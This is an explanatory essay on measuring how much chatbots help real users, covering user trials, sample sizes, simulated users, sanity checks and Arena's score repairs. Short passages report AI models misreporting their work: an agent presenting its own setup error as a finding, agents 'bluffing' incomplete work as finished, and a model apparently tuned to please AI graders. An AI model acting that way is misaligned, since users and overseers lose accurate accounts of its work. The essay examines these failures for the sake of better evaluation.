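| Model | Letters right | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Ease of use, out of 5 | Enjoyment, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 63% | 3.14 | 4.35 | 2.91 |
| TextBabbage, a smaller model | 47% | 2.27 | 3.78 | 2.19 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 2.20 | 3.08 | 1.66 |
| Davinci, not trained to follow instructions | 55% | 1.92 | 3.32 | 1.92 |

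TextBabbage came second on all three ratings but last on the crossword. It scored 8 or 9 points lower than Jumbo and Davinci, which is only about two standard errors, so it may not really have been worse. Still, going by the ratings, one would have expected it to be better. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the two models trained to follow instructions made mistakes in fluent, confident language, which users mistook for help.

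### ChatBench

HALIE's models are long obsolete, but *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a larger experiment with newer models, measured how much of a known gap between two chatbots remains when people use them. Its 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning came from MMLU. In the main study, 650 participants each answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, randomly chosen to be either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Participants earned $5, plus 10 cents for every right answer.

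GPT-4o led by 25 points when the models answered the questions alone. People using GPT-4o led by 9 points when participants went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 points when participants first had to attempt each question themselves.

The gap between the two models narrowed when people used them. GPT-4o did worse with users than alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. Llama did worse with users on 39% and better on 44%, partly because it made more mistakes than GPT-4o and users caught some of them.

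The conversations also suggest why GPT-4o's advantage shrank when people used it. A benchmark in effect simulates a user who passes on the question almost word for word and submits the model's answer. Only 34% of the conversations followed this pattern. Chang and colleagues also examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, working alone, had got the question right 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of the failures therefore began with the user's question, often because it left out information needed to solve a mathematics problem. GPT-4o itself sorted the conversations into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

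Solo scores differ from users' results partly because evaluators usually let the models reply only with a letter from A to D. Under that restriction, the models' accuracy differed from their users' by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 10 when the models could reply freely. An evaluator who can't afford a trial with users can at least let the models answer as they would in a chat.

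Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the participants had no personal interest in the questions. People with a real problem may describe it more carefully, which would preserve more of the gap, or they may not know which details matter.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

That second possibility is serious in medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), reports a trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the cases before, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

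Each participant was randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
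| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks it at the end | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming relevant conditions were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

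Much of the knowledge went unused because users left out information the chatbots needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out important symptoms. Users also had trouble picking out the relevant suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that users finally wrote down, 39% were relevant, which is hardly better than chance. The chatbots' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

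The trial assigned people to different chatbots, but its published significance tests compare each chatbot only with the control group. Without users, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 on the course of action. With 600 answers per group, a gap that large between their users would have been more than five standard errors. However, the test statistics imply that all three chatbot groups scored within about 2 points of the control group, so nearly all of GPT-4o's lead disappeared when people used the chatbots.

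The models were from 2024, and the participants acted out a written case rather than describing their own pain. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using them would also do better.

### METR's trials with programmers

People are also poor judges of how much a chatbot has helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested this with 16 programmers, who listed 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size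 of the slowdown is uncertain, but the programmers' estimate lies far outside that range.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took 18% less time for 10 programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes that the true gain was probably larger, because programmers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some programmers from taking part.

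Self-reports are a poor substitute for measuring what people achieve. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Neither trial compared one chatbot with another. Programmers in the first mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor, and the comparison was with working without AI. A trial that assigned people to chatbot A or B would avoid much of the problem with refusals, because everyone would get some AI. People who dislike their assigned chatbot could still drop out. Without a group working without AI, the trial could show that people achieve more with A than with B, but not whether either chatbot is better than none.

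### A laboratory trial with novices

A trial can also fail to find a difference because the task is too hard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

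Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The partial results favored the group with AI. At growing cells, the core task with the highest success rate, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI was ahead on 21. These results are weaker evidence than 22 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

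Using a model that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI as without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The range is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or some harm.

The trial can't show which chatbot helped most, because participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That design suited a study of AI in general. Comparing participants by the model they preferred would also have been unreliable, because the groups may have differed in other ways.

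### Designing a trial

Suppose a consumer organisation wants to offer travellers a chatbot that helps them claim compensation for cancelled flights, and has to choose between A and B. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write tasks with an outcome that someone can check. Each participant gets a case and has to work out how much the airline owes. Two specialists settle the right amounts beforehand. A small pilot shows which cases nearly everyone or nearly no one solves, and the organisation replaces most of those.
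2. Recruit people like the intended users. Here that means ordinary travellers, including some who rarely use chatbots. Lawyers would ask better questions and notice more errors.
3. Let chance decide who gets A, who gets B and who gets neither. If people could choose, the more experienced ones might prefer A and make it look better than it is. As with human raters, the chatbots' names should stay hidden.
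4. Give the control group its usual resources. The realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or the airline's website, not an empty room. The organisation also has to keep other chatbots out of this group. Hong and colleagues blocked them on participants' computers and on the network, and 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use of AI for the study.
5. Allow enough turns and time. People should write their own messages and be able to ask again. In HALIE's quiz, users gradually learned to include the answer options in their questions, so a trial that stops after one message would miss what practice adds. A small bonus for right answers gives people a reason to persist.
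6. Score the results blind and count everyone. Whoever marks the answers should not know which chatbot a participant had. People who give up count as failures in the group that chance put them in. Otherwise a confusing chatbot could gain from driving away the users who struggle most.

The organisation should also save the conversations. If A's users do no better than B's, the transcripts can show whether A never received the facts it needed, or gave the right amount but users didn't believe it. Having the chatbot ask for the flight details at the start might solve the first problem. It is also worth asking people how helpful they found the chatbot, as long as their answers don't replace the result.

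ChatBench tried two ways of measuring unaided performance. If participants attempt each case themselves before opening the chat, the organisation learns which answers the chatbot changed. In ChatBench, people who did this corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. But most travellers would go straight to the chatbot, and the difference between the two models was smaller when people had already answered on their own. To choose between A and B, it is better to let people go straight to the chatbot and measure unaided performance on separate cases.

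### How many people a trial needs

The calculation resembles the one for pairwise comparisons, except that two separate groups now contribute chance variation. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂ and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

For a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the gap must again be 3.24 standard errors, which gives

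n = 3.24² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 50% of B's users and 60% of A's find the right amount, then

n = 10.5 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 515

people per group, or 1,545 with a control group of the same size. Other gaps need very different numbers:

| Success rates | Gap | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 25 points | 74 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 515 |
| 50% and 59% | 9 points | about 640 |
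| 50% and 55% | 5 points | about 2,090 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 6.6 points | about 425 |

The gaps of 25, 9 and 5 points come from ChatBench's comparison of GPT-4o and Llama. The first is between the models' solo scores, and the other two are between their users' scores. An evaluator who planned a trial around the solo gap would recruit 74 people per group, but detecting the difference between users might take 640 or 2,090 per group. The last row applies to the laboratory trial. Even if AI had doubled the control group's success rate of 6.6%, reliably detecting the effect would have taken about 425 people per group, and the trial had 77.

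Giving each person several tasks reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because results from the same person are correlated. With nine cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the number of results needed per group grows by a factor of 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8, from 515 to 927, which 103 people can supply. The cases should also vary between participants, or the trial will show only which chatbot is better for those nine.

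Such a trial need not be very expensive if the task is short. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting platform fees, the models and the doctors' time. An eight-week laboratory trial would cost much more.

### Simulated users

A language model can play the user, which is cheaper than using human participants. The model receives a goal, writes the user's messages and responds to the chatbot's answers. The evaluator can then repeat the same conversation many times with each chatbot.

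In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used this method to test how models perform when a request arrives in pieces. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into their smallest parts. For example, the first part might ask how long a job will take, and later parts would add the speed of work, the amount to be done and a complication. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one part per turn. Over more than 200,000 conversations, 15 models scored an average of 39% lower than when they got the whole instruction at once.

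The rewording did not cause the drop, since the models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the parts together as a list. The models mainly became less consistent. Their best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then stick with it.

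For comparing chatbots, the differences between models matter more than the average. These are scores on two of the six kinds of task, writing program code and writing commands for other software:

| Task and model | Whole instruction at once | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 65.6 |
| Commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Commands, GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 62.9 |

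When the chatbots were given each instruction in pieces instead of all at once, Gemini's lead over Claude on code shrank from 19 points to 2.5. On commands, Gemini and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same when given the whole instruction, but GPT-4.1 led by 27 points when it came in pieces. An ordinary benchmark, which gives the whole instruction at once, would have missed that lead. Each kind of task had only about 100 instructions, so a difference of 2 or 3 points means little, but 27 points is too large to be luck.

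*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found the same pattern when it repeated the procedure with five models in September 2026. All five lost 14 to 22 points of accuracy, and the models that did best with complete instructions did not always lose the least.

Laban and Hayashi describe their simulation as a way to study models, not people. The test could be too hard because real users rarely give information in such small pieces, although two models that they tested with coarser splits already became unreliable when the instruction came in just two parts. The test is also too easy in some ways, because the simulated user stays on the subject and always ends up supplying everything the chatbot needs, which many of the Oxford participants did not do. Laban and Hayashi therefore think real conversations probably go worse.

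### How simulated users differ from people

Several studies have checked simulated users against real ones. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, while real people using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5%. The simulation also did not predict which cases people would find hard. Its success at naming conditions was unrelated to theirs, and its success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related.

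Two other studies used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI system handles customer service requests, such as returning an order, and a program checks whether it made the right changes to the records. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 requests to GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were easier to serve. They gave their details up front, stayed polite and rarely pushed back. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer.

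In the same study, the verdicts of the program that checked outcomes often differed from the human customers' judgments. The customers considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be incomplete or failed. Some customers may have been wrong about what had happened to their order, but people should still review a sample of an automatic check's verdicts before a trial relies on it.

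Results also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the shop assistant and changed only the simulated customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two evaluators who test the same chatbot with different simulated users could therefore get scores different enough to suggest two different chatbots.

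Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to real people. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulations. Some of this mismatch is expected because they had sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so five failures may partly reflect bad luck. But luck doesn't explain the differences between groups of people. GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American English, and the simulation predicted results less accurately for the second group. Evaluators can't detect that a chatbot serves some people worse than others if their simulated users have no background.

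The best evidence for simulation comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 conversations between people and chatbots about mathematics lessons and writing documents. When the simulated users received a profile of a real person's background and way of writing, their ratings of the chatbots had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments, which is close enough to be useful for a first ranking. But ratings don't measure how much people achieve, and HALIE found that crossword players can rate a model highly without doing well with it.

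Training a simulator on real conversations also helps. Chang and colleagues used simulators to predict how often people would get each ChatBench question right. For GPT-4o, an untrained simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the real results, worse than using the model's solo accuracy as the predictor (0.49). Training the simulator on conversations about other questions raised the correlation to 0.63. For Llama, the trained simulator was hardly better than solo accuracy, at 0.65 against 0.61. Collecting the training data also requires a trial with real people.

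Simulation can therefore show whether one chatbot copes better than another with a particular kind of user, such as one who reveals the facts slowly. It can't show how many real users behave like that, whether they would believe the answer, or whether they would have managed just as well with a search engine. We also don't know how often simulated users lead to the wrong ranking of chatbots. If they make every chatbot look 14 points better, the ranking stays the same. But Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each tested people with only one model as the assistant, so their human results can't show whether rankings from simulated users match those from real users.

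Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For the consumer organisation, simulation could narrow ten chatbots down to two. At 515 people per chatbot, this would reduce the trial from 5,150 people to 1,030, plus the control group. Including a chatbot that ranked lower in the simulation would be prudent, because otherwise the organisation could not learn from the trial that it had rejected the wrong one.

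## Checking that the test can detect a difference

Before using a test to compare two chatbots, an evaluator should try it on models whose results are predictable. A tie between the two chatbots means little if the same prompts and raters would also have shown a tie between a strong model and a much weaker one.

### A pair with a known gap

A *known-gap pair* is two models that other evidence has already shown to differ. For a test of financial advice, they could be two models that got 80% and 50% of a set of new calculation questions right. If their errors are independent, the stronger model alone is right on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of such questions, and the weaker model alone on 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Raters who notice every error, and call a tie when both models are right or both are wrong, would prefer the stronger model in 40 of every 50 comparisons that aren't ties, a win rate of 80%.

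If the win rate is far below that, the judgments can help to explain why:

| What happens | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Most pairs tie as "both good" | The prompts are too easy | Add harder prompts |
| Most pairs tie as "both bad" | The prompts are too hard | Add prompts of middling difficulty |
| Experts find errors that the raters missed | The raters lack time or knowledge | Supply reference answers or use experts |
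| The stronger model leads, but the interval includes 50% | There are too few judgments | Collect more |
| The weaker model wins | Style or a faulty scoring rule outweighs accuracy | Judge accuracy separately and check the rule |

The known gap between the two models should be about as large as the difference the evaluator wants to detect, because almost any test will separate a leading 2026 model from GPT-3.5. The gap should also have been measured on questions that neither model was trained on, because contamination could otherwise have created it.

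One pair of models is not enough if the stronger model also writes longer answers. Raters who always pick the longer answer would get the expected result without checking the quality of either answer. In a second pair, where the weaker model writes longer answers, these raters would wrongly prefer the weaker model.

With an expected win rate of 65% and 117 decisive judgments, even a good test will miss the difference one time in ten, so it makes sense to repeat a failed check before rebuilding the test.

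### One model against itself

The evaluator can also run an A/A test, which enters the same model twice under different labels. The two copies will not always tie, because a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, but each should win about half of the decisive comparisons.

Suppose 400 comparisons are decisive, so the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The first copy wins 212 of them, or 53%, which could easily be chance. But the answer on the left wins 232, or 58%, which is more than three standard errors above half. The raters favour the answer on the left, and this bias weakens the test even when sides are assigned at random. The evaluator can also check for this bias in the main comparison, since each model should appear on the left about half the time.

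If one copy wins significantly more often than the other, the procedure is probably treating them differently. For example, one may run on a slower server or receive a different hidden instruction. The evaluator should fix this difference before changing the prompts or the raters.

Repeating the same-model comparison also tests whether the error bars are accurate. At the 5% significance level, about one in twenty of these comparisons should show a significant difference. Four or more in twenty would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, and would suggest that the standard errors are too small, perhaps because the same raters judged many pairs. Clustering the standard errors by rater or using more raters would help.

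Raters who tossed a coin would pass the same-model check, so it is useful only alongside a known-gap pair.

### Versions of graded quality

A known-gap pair shows whether the test can detect one difference. To find the smallest difference it can detect, an evaluator can make a strong model worse by degrees. Suppose the strong model beats a weaker one 70% of the time. The evaluator replaces a random share of its answers with the weaker model's, then compares each mixture with new answers from the strong model. If ties are equally common throughout, the results should be:

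| Share of answers replaced | Expected win rate of the strong model | Decisive judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | about 6,600 |
| 25% | 55% | about 1,050 |
| 50% | 60% | 263 |
| 100% | 70% | 66 |

With 300 decisive judgments per comparison, the test should reliably detect the last two mixtures but not the first two. If it misses the 50% mixture as well, it needs harder prompts, better raters or more judgments.

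Companies also sell ready-made versions of a model in several sizes or with different reasoning effort settings. These are easier to use, but it is less certain which version is better. Smith and colleagues' raters, for example, barely distinguished BlenderBot from a much smaller version of it. Effort settings can also determine whether a model leads a ranking. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads one widely used index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at 62 points on a lower one.

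If a worse version scores higher than a better one, and collecting more judgments doesn't reverse the order, the scoring rule may be wrong. Arena had to fix two such rules in the autumn of 2026.

### Arena's repair of its steerability score

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models as *agents*, which use tools to carry out a job, for example by running commands or writing files. In this method, called Agent Arena (Arena, 2026), a user brings a real task and Arena assigns it to a model at random. Arena does not reveal the model's name, even after the user gives feedback.

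Arena collects signals from each session, such as clicks on "approve" or "disapprove", praise and complaints, responses to corrections, failed commands and attempts to use tools that don't exist, instead of having users vote between two answers. On each signal, a model's "net improvement" is its average result minus the average across all models. If four models succeed at 70%, 64%, 60% and 46% of their tasks, the average is 60% and the best model's net improvement is +10 points. Arena then averages the signals into one score.

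The random assignment makes the comparison fair, and there is plenty of data, with 160,480 tasks in one week around the launch. But neither could correct a badly chosen score. *Steerability* was supposed to show how well a model responds to its user's corrections. The original score considered only turns in which the user had corrected the model, and measured how often the model then fixed the error. Here are invented counts for two models:

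| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that the user corrects | 20 | 2 |
| Errors the model then fixes | 16 | 1 |
| **Old score** (errors fixed / errors made) | **80%** | **50%** |
| Errors left unfixed | 4 | 1 |
| Turns right the first time | 80 | 98 |

A is 30 points ahead on the old score, although it made ten times as many errors as B and left four times as many unfixed. The score also becomes less reliable as models improve, because it is based on fewer errors. B made only two, so fixing one more would have raised its score to 100%. The few errors that a strong model still makes may also be the hardest to fix.

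A check with graded versions would have revealed the fault. Suppose an evaluator modifies model B so that it makes 18 more careless mistakes and fixes 15 of them when the user points them out. B's errors rise from 2 to 20 and its repairs from 1 to 16, so its score rises from 50% to 80% even though it has become much worse to work with.

On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the score to include every turn it can judge, so a model now earns credit for getting something right the first time. Repeated corrections count more heavily against a model than a single correction that works. In a simplified version, a turn earns one point if it is right immediately, half a point if an error is fixed after correction and nothing if the error is never fixed. A then gets 80 + 8 = 88 points out of 100, and B gets 98 + 0.5 = 98.5. Arena explained that the newest models need fewer corrections and that the old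 score did not reflect this.

#### The command-line score

A similar fault affected the score for Bash, a program that runs typed commands. The score measured how many attempts a model needed to recover from a failed command, so sessions without failures didn't count. A model that failed on 30 of 100 commands but always recovered on the next attempt would outrank one that failed on only 2 but needed three attempts to recover each time.

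Arena replaced this score on 12 October with one based on failures per command. In the example, the second model's four unsuccessful retries now also count as failures, so the failure rates are 30% and 6%, which puts the models in the right order. Arena also replaced its simple rules for recognising failures and recoveries with a language model that judges each command's purpose and result. The rules had treated some harmless results as failures, such as a search that found nothing, and had missed errors hidden inside a chain of commands. They had also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even if it had nothing to do with the failure. Many models' scores changed after these revisions.

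A model could also improve the new score by running trivial commands. If 5 of its 50 commands fail, its failure rate is 10%, but running 50 more that never fail would halve that rate. A graded check could test for this too, by adding trivial commands to the record and seeing whether the score improves.

### Scores crowded near the maximum

A test can pass all these checks and still be too easy for the models being compared. If several models score within a few points of the maximum, the evaluator should look at the questions on which they differ. A model that gets 98% right makes half as many errors as one that gets 96%, but on 100 questions the difference is only two answers.

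A test can hide differences between models by being too easy or too hard, and the video game Slay the Spire shows both problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the leading models won over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. The basic level is too easy to separate the best models and the hardest is too difficult to separate the rest, so someone comparing the rest should try the levels in between.

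Similar scores don't always mean that a test is too easy. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, exists in a public version and in an extended one that Mercor, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, keeps private:

| Model | Public version | Mercor's private version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
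| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

The first four models are within 1.5 points of each other on the public version and within 5.1 points on the private one. Scores nearing the maximum could explain why the public results are so close, but not why Fable 5 moved from last on the public version to first on the private one. The other models may have had more exposure to the public tasks, or the new tasks or their grading may suit Fable better. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are needed, so an independent replication would be useful.

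The usual remedy for a test that has become too easy is to add harder questions. Removing easy ones can bias the comparison. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff at Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Removing the task leaves more room for improvement, but it also takes away credit that Fable had earned and weaker models might not have earned. It is better to keep the task when comparing these models and drop it from the next edition of the test.

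### Comparing the result with an independent measure

A second test that uses different tasks and graders is unlikely to share the first test's faults. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and it also tests models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee, and made one attempt per task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average.

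Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were also roughly tied on the benchmark index in November. But Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65% when Epoch graded their work by hand. None of the six models in that round met the standard for employees on any task.

Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that the scores may reflect success on the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to design workable experiments. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models instead of a mistake in its own setup.

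The 17-point gap is also less certain than it looks, because its standard error depends on how much the gap varies from task to task. With 11 tasks, as in October, a standard deviation of 20 points gives a standard error of 20/√11 ≈ 6.0, and the gap is convincing. If the standard deviation is 35 points, the standard error is 10.6, and the gap could be due to chance. Running each model twice on every task would show how much its score varies by chance.

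The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers more tasks, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). When the index was released, the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or about six projects, which was too few to distinguish the leading agents. Later rates were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Center for AI Safety had also improved the software that lets the models use tools, so not all of the increase came from the models.

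In November 2026, Anthropic published a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the 20-point gap is nearly five standard errors. The tie between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also matches Epoch's index, on which both scored 169 in October. However, Anthropic was reporting on its own models, and GPT-6 Astra is an older version than the one Epoch tested in November.

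### Capability, task choice or graders?

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. According to Mowshowitz, Astra was substantially ahead of Fable 5.2 on these tasks. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on the test. They are roughly tied on Epoch's index, Fable leads on Epoch's work tasks, and Astra leads on GDPx.

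Different strengths could explain much of this, because leads in different areas can cancel out on an overall index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which analyzed the previous versions, found that Astra set a record in mathematics with a score of 170, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Kan and colleagues likewise describe GPT-6.2 Astra as weak at software engineering.

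An evaluator's choice of tasks determines how much each strength counts. In GDPx's alignment field, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. Much of Astra's lead there came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data. If all 11 fields count equally, alignment adds 28.3/11, or about 2.6 points, to Astra's overall lead. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and left out others, such as government and real estate. That is reasonable, but it won't suit every buyer.

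The graders may matter too. Mowshowitz has the impression that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, even when that isn't what the user wanted. If so, it would do better on tests that use model judges than on Epoch's hand-graded tasks. This is one commentator's view, but it could be tested by having the same people and the same model judge grade both models' work on both sets of tasks. If Fable leads on Epoch's tasks and Astra leads on GDPx with both kinds of grader, the tasks explain the reversal. If people prefer Fable's work on both sets and the model judge prefers Astra's, the graders explain it.

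When two measures disagree, an evaluator shouldn't simply adjust one until it matches the other. Someone choosing an AI for research work has good reason to give more weight to Epoch's tasks than to an index of benchmarks, while a chip designer may learn more from GDPx.

### What makes a test of usefulness valid

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or usefulness. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, and about half were meant to measure abstract qualities that were not clearly defined. The review recommends that evaluators define the quality, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, analyse the errors and explain why the score supports their claim.

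A test of financial reasoning that rejects right amounts in the wrong format, for example, partly measures something else, obedience to formatting instructions.

For interactive usefulness, the user trials suggest some more specific criteria. Agent Arena meets several of them:

| Criterion | Agent Arena |
|---|---|
| The people and tasks match the claim | Real users bring their own tasks, but they are people who chose to visit Arena |
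| People write their own messages and decide when to stop | Yes |
| Chance decides which chatbot each person gets | Yes |
| Someone able to recognise errors checks what people achieved | Not in general; several signals depend on the user's reaction |
| Attempts that people abandon also count | Only partly; someone who gives up may never click "disapprove" |
| The test includes people's usual alternative | No; it compares each model with the average model |

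The fourth criterion matters most for detecting capability. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may approve the result, so a model that bluffs well could score higher. Having experts inspect a random sample of approved work would show how often it is incomplete.

A net improvement of +10 points doesn't show that a model is better than no AI unless the comparison includes what people would usually use instead. The average also changes as models are added or removed, so a model's score can fall just because its competitors improved.

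### Planning one comparison

Suppose a debt-advice charity wants to know which of two chatbots answers borrowers' questions more accurately. It expects ties on 40% of the questions. The table is a plan it could write before seeing any results:

| Step | Plan | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A and B differ in how often they correctly answer borrowers' questions that need a calculation | The charity wants to know whether borrowers choose cheaper loans: run a trial with users |
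| Smallest difference that matters | A 60% win rate with ties dropped, or 12 more wins than losses per 100 questions | A smaller difference would affect the choice: collect more judgments |
| Prompts | 450 new questions in the usual mix of enquiries, unpublished, with web search off | A pilot produces mostly "both right": add harder questions and weight the results |
| Chatbots | Current versions at the settings borrowers would use, with one answer per question | A company updates its model during the test: start again |
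| Raters | 30 advisers judge 15 pairs each, using worked solutions, with names hidden and sides random | Advisers disagree with the solutions: have a specialist review them |
| Question | "Which answer is more accurate?", with "both right" and "both wrong" as ties | The charity also wants to know which style people like: ask a separate group |
| Known-gap check | 200 comparisons of two other models, with an expected win rate of at least 65% | The test finds no difference: repeat it, then look for the cause |
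| Same-model check | 200 comparisons of one model with itself, also counted by side | One copy or side wins too often: correct the procedure |
| Graded versions and maximum | Replace half of a strong model's answers with a weaker model's; check how many questions both models get right | The mixture scores as well as the original, or nearly all answers are right: revise the scoring or the prompts |
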